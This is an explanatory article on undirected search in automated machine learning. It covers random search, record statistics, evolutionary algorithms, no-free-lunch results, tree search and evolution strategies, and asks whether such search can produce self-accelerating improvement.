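# Undirected search and self-accelerating improvement in automated machine learning

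## What undirected search is, and the argument that it cannot feed on itself

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, uses computation to choose a machine-learning system's architecture, settings or learning rule, which engineers otherwise choose by hand. Some AutoML methods use a good deal of knowledge about the problem, while others do little more than generate variants, test them and keep the ones that score well. Computer scientists call the second approach undirected or blind search, and its main forms are random search, evolutionary algorithms and Monte Carlo tree search.

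AI forecasters are interested in AutoML because it is an existing case of machines improving machine-learning systems. If this process fed on itself, each gain would bring the next one sooner. Whether a search speeds up as it succeeds is a different question from how slow it is, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from keeping the two separate. The common objection that blind search is far too inefficient to feed on itself confuses them.

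### The loop

According to *Automated Machine Learning in Practice* (2019), a complete AutoML pipeline cleans the data, constructs and selects input features, chooses a model, tunes its settings, and combines the best trained models into an ensemble. The search inside such a pipeline is a loop that proposes a candidate, trains it, scores it, and keeps or discards it. Each pass through the loop is a trial, and the set of all candidates the search can propose is its search space.

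Suppose a search has to choose two settings for a neural network. The learning rate, which can be anything from 0.005 to 0.2, controls how far each training step moves the network's weights. Training is slow if the rate is too small and overshoots if it is too large. The depth is the number of layers, which can be any whole number from 4 to 24. The search tries 12 layers and a rate of 0.02, trains that network for five minutes, and measures its error on text held back from training. If the error is the lowest so far, the search saves the pair as the new best. Then it tries another pair.

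Those ranges come from an experiment in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026), which tuned 14 settings of a language model with about 50 million parameters, including its depth and several learning rates. Each trial took five minutes on one graphics processor, and each run lasted 24 hours, enough for 288 full trials. With only two settings, a run could cover most of the 420 combinations of 21 depths and 20 learning rates, and trying them all would take about a day and a half. Fourteen settings with ten values each make a hundred trillion combinations, which would take about 950 million years to try. The result therefore depends on which few hundred candidates the search proposes.

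### Grades of direction

The simplest method draws every candidate independently at random. The search uses the scores only to choose which candidate to report at the end, so they never affect later draws. Even so, *Lecture Notes* (2019), a course text on optimisation for machine learning, recommends random search with a doubled budget as a hard-to-beat baseline for more sophisticated methods.

Evolutionary algorithms add selection by copying good candidates with random changes and discarding others. A candidate with 12 layers and a learning rate of 0.02 might produce one with 13 layers and the same rate, or one with 12 layers and a rate of 0.03. A genetic algorithm also recombines candidates, taking the depth of one and the learning rate of another. Monte Carlo tree search arranges the choices in a decision tree, with the depth at one fork and the learning rate at the next, and runs random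 trials on branches that have scored well or that it has rarely visited. These methods use past scores to choose where to search next, but the changes they make are still random.

A statistical model of the score goes further, because it changes which trials are proposed. Bayesian optimisation predicts the score across the whole search space, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and uses both to pick the next trial. Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES) draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution. As results come in, it moves the distribution's centre, widens or narrows it, and tilts it. For example, if deep networks have done well only at low learning rates, later draws tend to pair deep networks with low learning rates.

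When the score varies smoothly with a number, calculus gives the direction in which to change that number, so the search need not try other directions. Training uses these directions, called gradients, to adjust the network's weights, and each five-minute trial in the example contains many such steps. Depth has no gradient because a network can have 12 layers or 13, but nothing in between. The most directed proposals come from a source that knows the field, such as an engineer or a language model trained on what engineers have written. Either can suggest a lower learning rate because the error is fluctuating in a familiar way.

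More direction does not always produce a better result. The table shows each method's average score over three runs in the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues. Scores are in bits per byte of unseen text, and lower is better. Every method started from a configuration that scored about 0.991.

| Method | What shapes the next proposal | Best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
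| Random search | Nothing | 0.9873 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | A cloud fitted to past results | 0.9785 | 16% |
| TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation | A statistical model of past results | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Language model (Qwen3.5-27B) choosing the 14 settings | Trial history and general knowledge | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Language model (Claude Opus 4.6) editing the training code | Trial history and general knowledge | 0.9770 | 5% |
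| Centaur, CMA-ES joined to Claude Opus 4.6 | The fitted cloud, trial history and general knowledge | 0.9739 | 17% |

The language model that could only choose the 14 settings stayed close to its starting point and did worse than random search. Two other methods built on language models were given the full trial history but still ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search. The comparison covers one small task with three runs per method, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence, but the gap between random search and the statistical methods is several times the spread between runs of random search.

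Undirected search, in the strict sense, proposes candidates without using a model of why candidates succeed, and results affect it only by determining which candidates it keeps. Random trials, ordinary evolutionary algorithms and Monte Carlo tree search with random trials meet that description, but gradients and expert proposals do not. People disagree about the statistical methods. CMA-ES is an evolution strategy by name and ancestry, and *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), a standard review, groups evolution strategies with Bayesian optimisation among the more advanced methods. Neither CMA-ES nor Bayesian optimisation explains why a rate of 0.02 suits 12 layers, but both use results to reshape their proposals, which puts them outside the strict sense. The boundary between statistical methods and expert proposals is also unclear, since *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026)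 models a language-model agent as a rule that maps the history of results to the next configuration, a description that fits a Bayesian optimiser equally well.

Some of the credit for what AutoML finds also belongs to the people who defined the search space. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, a forum essay, points out that automated tuning and architecture search adjust a handful of numbers inside an algorithm that people designed. Ferreira and colleagues extracted their 14 settings from the training script automatically, but they set the ranges by hand, using what they knew about sensible values. Undirected search over well-chosen ranges therefore relies on a good deal of human knowledge.

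### Improving, improving the improver, and accelerating

Suppose the loop runs overnight and finds a better depth and learning rate. This improves the network but not the search, which will draw its next candidates exactly as it did before.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of self-improvement in robots, distinguishes the learner, which acquires an ability, from the learning procedure that trains it and the improver that revises the procedure. In AutoML the improver is usually a search, and it stays as its designers wrote it. Some architecture searches use a controller, a network that proposes architectures and learns from their accuracy, but the rule that trains the controller stays fixed.

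Many writers reserve the term recursive self-improvement for systems that improve their improver. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, requires a system to get "better at getting better". Luo and colleagues propose an experimental test of this. An improver that has retained knowledge from earlier repairs must produce better learning procedures, on new failures, than the same improver without that knowledge, and must then use the knowledge to make a better revision of itself. They found no robot study that had isolated such a gain. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, instead classify systems by how improvement is judged. If a fixed outside test determines what counts as better, they call the process bounded self-refinement, and nearly all the work they surveyed falls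 into this category. A program that rewrites its own search code against a fixed benchmark would still count as bounded.

An improved improver does not guarantee acceleration. Yampolskiy's illustration is a program that optimises code for speed and then goes to work on its own source. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. (His own definition excludes this case, since he expects truly recursive improvements to become more substantial with time, and so acceleration is already part of what he means by the word.)

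Progress can also speed up while no system improves its improver, simply because somebody buys more processors. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes how research can accelerate in calendar time even as each further improvement takes more work, when more people work in parallel and share what they find. Self-accelerating improvement therefore has to mean improvement whose rate rises because of improvement already made, with outside resources held constant. One line of algebra captures it:

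dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is capability and the left-hand side is the rate at which it grows. The constant k covers everything that sets the general pace, including the supply of processors. The returns exponent r measures how past gains affect the present rate. If r is negative, each gain slows the next; if r is zero, capability grows by the same amount every year. If r is positive, the yearly amount rises, but the yearly percentage rises only if r is above 1. With r at 0.5, a fourfold increase in capability doubles the absolute rate and halves the percentage rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "self-sustaining acceleration" only in the percentage sense, so two people may agree on r and still disagree about whether progress is accelerating.

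### The argument against acceleration

The idea that machine intelligence might grow in this way goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument relies on the machine being a better designer than any person, and he did not address whether a process that designs nothing could set off the same chain of improvements.

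Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast Good's claim as a question about returns, meaning how much further improvement a given improvement produces. He compared it to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows or dies out depending on the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In the first pile that number was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes because some of the neutrons came from fission products that take time to decay. With the same factor and no delay, the count would still have grown without levelling off, but it would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

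Yudkowsky also described, without endorsing it, the argument that self-improvement would fizzle out because search spaces are exponentially large, the easy discoveries come early, and returns grow only logarithmically with the work. Other writers have applied parts of this argument to blind search. Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, argues that a learning agent can overcome the limits of its own structure only through slow evolutionary change or blind search, which in a complex environment requires evolutionary timescales or improbable luck. The forum essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argues that intelligence faces similar limits, because it too depends on luck for real novelty and the distance between discoveries grows. The news site Mind Matters (2020) published the broadest claim, that optimising for an objective cannot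 yield fundamental insights at all. The argument about acceleration does not depend on this claim, which concerns what search can ever find.

Put together, the argument runs:

1. Undirected search needs very many trials for each gain.
2. Gains become rarer as the system improves.
3. What the search finds does not make its next proposals any better.
4. So improvement by undirected search does not accelerate.

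*Against the singularity hypothesis* identifies three components in claims of this kind: a quantity, its accelerating growth, and a resulting break in human history. The argument is only against the accelerating growth.

Premise 1 can be tested by counting the trials needed per gain in random and evolutionary searches and in natural selection. How long each trial takes also matters, since a wasteful search may still be practical if each test takes seconds. Searches in which a language model writes the variants show how much the count can fall when the proposals are better. In the equation, this evidence bears first on k. Dividing k by a thousand makes every stage take a thousand times as long but does not change r.

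The evidence for premise 2 comes from success density, the fraction of proposals that meet a stated standard, such as beating the current best. One can write the chance that a trial improves on level A as proportional to A^(-α), where the thinning exponent α measures how fast improvements become rarer as A rises. Part of this thinning is mathematical, and part depends on whether selection or a richer search space keeps new improvements within reach.

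Premise 3 holds for the overnight search over depths and learning rates. It is less certain when the search is over systems that themselves search. The usual example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the retained result as a modified agent that takes part in the next cycle. Whether the premise holds there depends on whether the modification makes later cycles go better. Even if it does, under the condition in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the feedback amplifies itself only if each gain adds more research productivity than the growing difficulty takes away.

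The conclusion also requires the assumption that a search cannot find ways to run more trials on the same hardware. The rate of improvement is the number of trials per day, times the chance that a trial succeeds, times the size of the average gain. Premises 2 and 3 concern only the chance of success. A search might still find something, such as faster training code, that lets it run more trials per day, even if its proposals remain as blind as before. Chen and colleagues list AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, among the systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development.

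## Independent random trials: why each further gain takes longer

Random search draws every candidate independently, so a short probability calculation is enough to work out how fast it improves. This makes it the natural baseline for the argument's first two premises, that gains take many trials and that they become rarer.

### Waiting for a success

If the success density is p, each trial has probability p of meeting the standard, and the search needs 1/p trials on average to find a success. When one setting in twenty is good enough, that average is 20 trials.

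By chance, some searches take much longer than average, so it is often more useful to know how many trials make success nearly certain. The chance that T trials all fail is (1 − p)^T, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^T. If p is 0.05, the chance that 60 trials all fail is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so 60 random trials have about a 95% chance of finding a setting in the top 5%. *Random Search for Hyperparameters*, a teaching page, gives the general rule that succeeding with probability 1 − δ takes log δ / log(1 − p) trials. This number does not depend on how many hyperparameters are being tuned, so it is the same for two as for fourteen.

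A top-5% setting is only better than 95% of the other settings in the same space, so it may still be poor if the space is badly chosen. The 60-trial rule also doesn't help find rare candidates. If only one candidate in a billion meets the standard, 60 trials have about six chances in a hundred million of finding one, and a 95% chance requires three billion trials. At five minutes per trial on one processor, that would take about 28,000 years. Google's AutoML-Zero, which assembled learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, searched a space where acceptable candidates are far rarer than one in twenty.

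In ordinary tuning the success density can be quite high. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models of several sizes with randomly drawn settings. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss attainable at that size, so the average wait for one was about 13 trials. Among models with 134 million parameters, the share was 28.1% and the average wait was fewer than 4 trials. Some purposes require a stricter standard. To fit an accurate scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and training data, the researchers needed the best of 256 settings at each size. With only 4 settings per size, no law was visible.

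Independent trials can also run at the same time. *Quasi-random search*, part of Google's guide to tuning neural networks, reports that when a method does not adapt to earlier results, running its trials in parallel or one after another makes no statistical difference. A thousand processors can therefore finish the search a thousand times faster, although it still needs just as many trials.

### How often the search beats its own best

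In a search for improvements, each new candidate has to beat the best one so far, so the standard rises with every success. With a fixed standard, successes would arrive at a steady rate. Statisticians call a trial that beats all earlier trials a record.

The chance of a record is easy to find. After n independent trials from the same distribution, each of the n is equally likely to be the best. The chance that the latest one is the best is therefore 1/n. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records:

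1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

Sabhapandit's lecture notes *Extremes and Records* (2019) derive the same result. On average, a search produces about 7.5 records in its first thousand trials and 14.4 in its first million, so the next 999,000 trials produce fewer records than the first thousand. The overnight run of 288 trials would produce about six, including the first trial, which is automatically a record.

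The derivation uses only comparisons between scores, so it holds for any continuous distribution, whatever the scores measure. Continuity rules out ties. On a test marked out of 100, many candidates would tie with the best, and strict records would be rarer. According to *Record statistics of integrated random walks and the random acceleration process* (2021), Chandler was the first to study records in independent observations, and Rényi separately laid the foundations of a more theoretical treatment.

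The number of records varies between runs, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 after a thousand trials, so 5 or 10 records would be unremarkable. Records are independent of one another, as *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) explains, so several in quick succession don't make another more likely.

By the same reasoning, after n trials, the chance that no new record occurs by the time the total reaches m is n/m. The search therefore has an even chance of needing at least double its current total of trials before it improves again, and a one-in-ten chance of needing at least ten times that total. At a steady rate of trials, the median wait equals the time the search has already run, so after a year it is another year.

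The mean wait is infinite. *A record-driven growth process* (2008) gives the distribution of record times. The chance that the second record comes later than trial k falls off only as 1/k, which is too slow for the average to be finite, and for later records it falls off slightly more slowly. The earlier average wait of 1/p was finite because p was fixed, whereas here p depends on how good the current best is. In a few runs, an exceptional candidate appears early, and the wait for a better one is so long that these runs dominate the average.

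For independent trials, the second premise holds whatever the search is looking for. The chance of beating the current best falls on average as 1/n, where n is the number of trials. This rate describes how often improvements come, but not how large they are.

### How much better the best becomes

The size of the improvements depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly candidates become rarer as scores rise. For any tail, a quick estimate of the best score among n candidates is the score that one candidate in n exceeds, since the best usually lies near it.

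For an exponential tail, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x). Setting this equal to 1/n gives x = ln n as an estimate of the best of n trials. The average best is about ln n + 0.58, which is also the expected number of records, because each record beats the last by one unit on average.

A normal distribution (the bell curve) has a thinner tail, and the best of n draws from it grows roughly as √(2 ln n). This estimate is too high at realistic sample sizes. At n = 100 it gives 3.0 standard deviations, when the true figure is 2.5. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer formula, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, for samples of up to 100 million.

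A Pareto tail is much heavier. The chance that a trial exceeds x is x^(−α), so the best result from n trials grows as n^(1/α). Here α is the thinning exponent from the argument against acceleration, and it is used in growth models to determine whether improvement speeds up.

The table gives the expected best of n trials. The last normal figure comes from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

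| Trials | Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Exponential (multiples of the mean) | Pareto, α = 2 (multiples of the lowest score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 14.4 | 1,770 |
| 10 billion | 6.4 | 23.6 | 177,000 |

Going from a thousand trials to a million raises the typical best result by 1.6 standard deviations under the normal distribution, but multiplies it by 32 under the Pareto. The Pareto search still has diminishing returns in this example, since a hundred times as many trials make the best result only ten times as good. If α were below 1, the typical best result would grow faster than the number of trials. The percentage gain per trial would still fall, because each doubling of the trials multiplies the best result by the same factor but takes twice as many trials as the previous doubling.

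### The choice of scale

The same results can have an exponential tail on one scale and a Pareto tail on another. Suppose a search tries random changes to a program, and one candidate in 4 runs at least twice as fast as the original, one in 16 at least four times as fast, and one in 64 at least eight times as fast. The tail is exponential when speed-up is measured in doublings, because only a quarter of the candidates that reach one doubling reach the next. If speed-up is instead measured as a multiple s of the original speed, the chance of a speed-up of at least s is 1/s², which is a Pareto tail with α = 2.

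In general, if the logarithm of performance exceeds x with probability e^(−αx), then substituting y = e^x shows that performance exceeds y with probability y^(−α).

The best of a million such programs would be about ten doublings faster than the original, or a thousand times as fast. Running four million trials instead would add one more doubling. Quadrupling the work therefore improves the result by 10% when measured in doublings and by 100% when measured in speed. The number of records is the same on both scales, since taking logarithms does not change which candidate is better.

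The choice of scale matters for the claim, which Yudkowsky described, that returns grow only logarithmically with the work. If capability is already measured on a logarithmic scale, logarithmic returns mean that the underlying quantity grows as a power of the work. The appropriate scale depends on what the improvement is for. There is a good case for measuring program speed on a linear scale, because a program that runs twice as fast can do twice as many trials in a day.

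Changing the scale does not always produce a Pareto tail. If the number of doublings in speed followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, the best of a million trials would typically be 4.9 doublings above the mean, or about 29 times as fast. The best speedup grows faster than the logarithm of the number of trials, n, but eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of n.

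### Scores with a limit, and why few settings matter

Many machine-learning scores have a limit. Error cannot fall below zero, and the loss cannot fall below that of the best setting in the search space. *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (2020) explains that the best of a large sample can follow only three shapes of distribution: the Gumbel for normal and exponential tails, the Fréchet for Pareto tails, and the Weibull for tails that end at a limit.

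Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, worked out the limited case for tuning. Near the best combination of hyperparameters, the loss rises in every direction like the sides of a bowl. The combinations within a gap g of the best loss occupy a volume proportional to g^(d/2), where d is the effective number of hyperparameters, counting only those that noticeably affect the loss. The best of n random trials typically falls within a volume proportional to 1/n, so the remaining gap shrinks as n^(−2/d), ignoring random variation between training runs.

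Halving the gap therefore takes twice as many trials if the effective number of settings is two, four times as many if it is four, and 128 times as many if it is fourteen. To test the theory, the researchers trained 1,024 random configurations each of a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier. The predicted progress of random search stayed within the 95% confidence bands in all three.

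The original argument for random search already emphasized the importance of the effective number. In the early 2010s, researchers usually tuned by hand or by grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen values for each setting. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) repeated an earlier set of grid searches using random trials. They tuned seven settings of a neural network on eight image-classification data sets and found that 8 random trials did at least as well as grids averaging 100 trials.

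Their explanation was that only one to four of the seven settings mattered on any one data set. If only one of two settings matters, a three-by-three grid tests just three values of it in nine trials, while nine random trials test nine. The researchers could not have left the unimportant settings out of the grid, because these differed between data sets. The learning rate always mattered, but the number of hidden units was important on some data sets and a penalty on large weights on others.

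Random search's advantage over grids also depended on the search space. When Bergstra and Bengio added several ways of preprocessing the images, many of them harmful, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently. With 64 or more trials, it found better results than it had in the smaller space. The added options lowered the success density but raised the best available score.

Random search has no such advantage when many choices have to be right at once. If a program has ten parts, each part has ten possible versions, and only one combination works, the success density is one in ten billion. Independent trials would take ten billion attempts on average to find that combination, because a candidate with nine correct parts scores no better than one with none, and even if it scored better, later trials would not build on it.

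## Mutation, selection and tree search: what keeping the best candidates adds

A search that builds on its best candidate can find the ten-part program far sooner than independent draws if the score counts correct parts, but not if only the complete program scores. Suppose the search copies its best program, switches one randomly chosen part to a different version, and keeps the copy if the score does not fall. Each trial then has a 1 in 90 chance of correcting any particular wrong part. When the score counts correct parts, the search needs about 264 trials on average even if all ten parts start out wrong, compared with ten billion for independent draws.

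### The simplest evolutionary algorithm

Mathematicians have worked out how much selection saves in some simple cases. The candidate is usually a string of n bits, each 0 or 1, and the target is the string of all ones. The simplest algorithm keeps one parent and makes one child at a time, so its name is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr (2018), in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, set out its steps:

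1. Draw a random string and score it.
2. Copy the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/n.
3. Score the copy. If it does at least as well as the parent, it becomes the new parent.
4. Go back to step 2.

On average one bit flips per copy. In about 37% of copies no bit flips, and practical programs skip those copies instead of scoring them again. Occasionally several bits flip together, which matters when no single flip helps.

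With n = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible strings, and only one is the target. How long the search takes depends on the scoring rule.

Suppose first that every correct bit earns a point. A trial has about a 1 in 270 chance of flipping one particular wrong bit and nothing else. With 50 wrong bits, about one trial in five improves the string, and with one wrong bit left, only one in 270 does. Adding up the expected trials for each improvement gives a total of roughly e·n·ln n, or 1,250. A more exact formula that Carvalho Pinto and Doerr quote gives about 1,070.

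Improvements become rarer here too, and the last ten bits take about 70% of the trials. But the waits stay far shorter than in random search. The longest wait, for the last bit, averages about 270 trials.

Now suppose the score is the number of ones before the first zero. To raise it, the search has to flip that zero without flipping any of the ones before it, which takes about 170 trials on average. Later bits are already ones half the time by chance, so the search needs only about 50 such gains, and the total is about 8,600 trials, or 0.86n². According to *The (1+1) Elitist Black-Box Complexity of LeadingOnes* (2016), Rudolph designed this problem to disprove Mühlenbein's conjecture that the algorithm never needs more than order n log n trials when the score has a single peak.

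A third rule creates a gap just before the target. The score rises with each correct bit until only k are wrong, then drops for every string closer to the target except the target itself. The search gets stuck at the edge of the gap until it flips all k wrong bits in one trial. At n = 100, the probability in *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) gives an average wait of about 26,800 trials for two bits and 2.65 million for three, and each further bit multiplies the wait by about a hundred.

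If only the complete answer scores, every other string scores the same, so the search accepts every copy and moves at random. It does no better than independent draws. At a billion trials a second, 1.3 × 10^30 trials would take about 40 trillion years.

| What the score rewards | Growth with n | Trials at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Every correct bit (OneMax) | e·n·ln n | 1,250 |
| Correct bits, but only in order (LeadingOnes) | 0.86n² | 8,600 |
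| Every correct bit, until two must change together (Jump, k = 2) | order n² | 26,800 |
| Every correct bit, until three must change together (Jump, k = 3) | order n³ | 2.65 million |
| Only the complete answer | order 2^n | 1.3 × 10^30 |

The names in brackets are standard. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) credits the growth rates for the first three problems to Droste and colleagues (2002).

The algorithm and the number of strings are the same in every row, so the size of a search space does not determine how long a search takes. Search time depends more on whether the score rewards intermediate steps and, when it does not, on how many changes have to happen together. The argument Yudkowsky described, that self-improvement would fizzle out, however, relies partly on search spaces being exponentially large.

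Recombination can save some further trials. *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023) gives order n log n trials as the best possible result on OneMax for algorithms that build each candidate from a single parent and treat all bits alike. A genetic algorithm can combine two parents that have different bits right. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr showed that a simple genetic algorithm needs fewer trials than any such mutation-only method, as long as it does not evaluate exact copies of a parent. A more elaborate one, which adjusts its own settings as it runs, needs only order n trials. At n = 100, these savings are small compared with the effect of the scoring rule.

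### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, which seems to rule out any general advantage for selection.

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is any function that gives each candidate a score. The theorem averages performance over all such functions, and *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains that each has equal weight. After any given number of trials, all methods that never test the same candidate twice have the same average performance, whatever measure one uses to judge the scores they have found.

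For example, with three candidates that can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible scoring functions. If the first candidate scores 1, four functions remain. The second candidate scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, and so does the third. The first result therefore gives no reason to test either remaining candidate before the other. The same reasoning applies with more candidates.

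A later, sharper version of the theorem shows how much the result depends on the equal weighting. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the result holds for a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that if a function is in the set, so is every function that assigns the same scores to the candidates in a different order.

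Few sets meet this condition. The eight functions in the small example form 255 non-empty sets, of which 15 are closed under permutation. With ten candidates instead of three, the share falls to about one in 10^305. That count alone does not prove that real problems fall outside the closed sets, because real problems are not a random sample of sets. A better reason to think they do is that similar candidates usually have similar scores. A network with 13 layers tends to perform much like one with 12, and reshuffling the scores would destroy that resemblance. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint argue that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation.

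Two of the theorem's other conditions also fail in many searches. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out that real algorithms often retest candidates, as the (1+1) algorithm does in more than a third of its trials. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* reports that almost no theorem of this kind holds when candidates vary continuously, as learning rates do.

The theorem also cannot be an objection to undirected search in particular, because it applies equally to Bayesian optimisers, language models and engineers. If real problems met its conditions, no amount of expertise would beat guessing. The theorem does imply that a search succeeds only when its way of making changes suits the problem. Mutation suits problems in which small changes usually have small effects, and it gains nothing when the scores of neighbouring candidates are unrelated.

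### Searching a tree of choices

Monte Carlo tree search selects among partial candidates as well as complete ones. In each trial, the search follows the tree from the top, picking a branch at each fork by a fixed rule, until it reaches an unexplored part and adds a new branch there. It then makes the remaining choices at random, scores the result, and adds that score to the record of every branch on the path.

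The standard rule for picking a branch, UCT, chooses the one with the highest value of

mean score + c·√(ln N / n)

where N is the number of trials that have reached the fork, n is the number that took this branch, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is the exploration bonus.

Suppose the search must choose between a shallow network and a deep one, scores run from 0 to 1, and c is √2. The search has tried shallow networks 40 times, with a mean score of 0.60, and deep ones 10 times, with a mean of 0.55. The bonus is 0.44 for the shallow branch and 0.88 for the deep one. The totals are 1.04 and 1.43, so the search tries a deep network next, even though deep networks have a lower mean score.

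A branch's bonus grows while the search does not visit it, because N rises and n does not, so the search keeps returning to every branch. Coquelin and Munos (2007) explain in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* that this guarantees convergence. The total score lost by not always taking the best path eventually grows only as the logarithm of the number of trials, so the average loss per trial falls towards zero.

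UCT can take a very long time to find the best result, however. Coquelin and Munos constructed a tree in which every step towards the best result looks like a mistake. With ten forks, leaving the main path at the first fork scores 0.9, leaving at the second scores 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the tenth. Staying on the path through all ten forks scores 1. Trying each of the tree's 11 endings once would find the best one. UCT gets high scores near the top and poor ones further down, so it spends nearly all its trials on the early exits.

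They proved that even a version of the rule with a larger bonus needs a number of trials that grows doubly exponentially with the depth, so each extra fork roughly squares the number. The standard rule needs even more trials, a number given by a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the depth. The bonus comes from a formula for independent scores drawn from a fixed distribution, but the scores below a fork change as the search changes its choices there.

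Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proofs. They also extended the double-exponential result to the tree search in AlphaGo and its successors, game-playing programs that use a trained network to guide the search. The result concerns a tree designed to mislead, in which the scores of partial choices are worse than no information. The programs play extremely well, so the result does not describe how tree search usually behaves.

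### Estimating a direction from scores alone

The weights of a neural network are continuous numbers, and changing them slightly usually changes the score only slightly. This suits mutation, but a network may have billions of weights.

An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of a network, scores them all, and combines the alterations. In the simplest version, each of N copies adds random noise ε to every weight. The strategy converts each copy's score into a z-score, Z, which is the number of standard deviations by which the copy is above or below the average of the group. It then moves the original weights θ by

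Δθ = (α/N)·(Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + ... + Z_N ε_N)

where α sets the size of the step. Copies that did better than average pull the weights towards their own noise, and copies that did worse push the weights away from theirs. The noise itself is blind, but every score helps to determine the next starting point, including the bad ones. This puts evolution strategies on the edge of undirected search, close to CMA-ES, although the simplest version does not reshape its noise as CMA-ES does.

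The average approximates the gradient but takes a lot of computation. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) gives the intuition that a gradient for d weights supplies d numbers, while a score supplies one. According to *Zeroth-order parallel sampling* (2026), replacing the exact gradient with an estimate from a single random direction multiplies the required computation by a factor of order d.

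The size of the factor depends on what the search can measure. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013), for problems shaped like a single bowl, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of d/ε² steps if each step can compare two scores under the same conditions. With full gradients, the factor d disappears. With only one noisy score per step, the number of steps grows at least as fast as d². *Stochastic Zeroth Order Gradient and Hessian Estimators* (2022) explains that exact scores allow much faster progress than noisy ones, but researchers have not yet settled how much the number of steps must grow with dimension when scores are exact.

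Backpropagation, the usual training method, computes the gradient for all of a network's weights with only a few times the computation needed to score the network once. For a network with 7 billion weights, an evolution strategy might therefore seem to need billions of trials to match one ordinary training step. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues similarly that in a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the useful one, and that a practical number of copies does not change this. It concludes that direct evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable on language models.

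### Evolution strategies on language models

Experiments since 2025 have nevertheless improved large language models using very few copies per step. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every weight in models of up to 8 billion parameters using 30 copies per step. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies on networks with at most a few million parameters.

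The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, which use gradients to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each method scored the same total number of practice answers. Averaged over seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, PPO by 17.9 and GRPO by about 21. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 66.8% with evolution strategies and to 55.1% with PPO.

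An independent comparison did not reproduce this lead. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested two small models on four tasks and found GRPO ahead in seven of the eight cases, usually by three or four points. The two studies differed mostly in their results for GRPO. On Countdown with the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO reached at most 14.8% in Qiu and colleagues' experiment and 56.4% in the later one, while evolution strategies reached 37.3% and 53.0%. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the disagreement. Together, the studies support the claim that evolution strategies can come close to gradient-based training on these tasks, but not that they are better.

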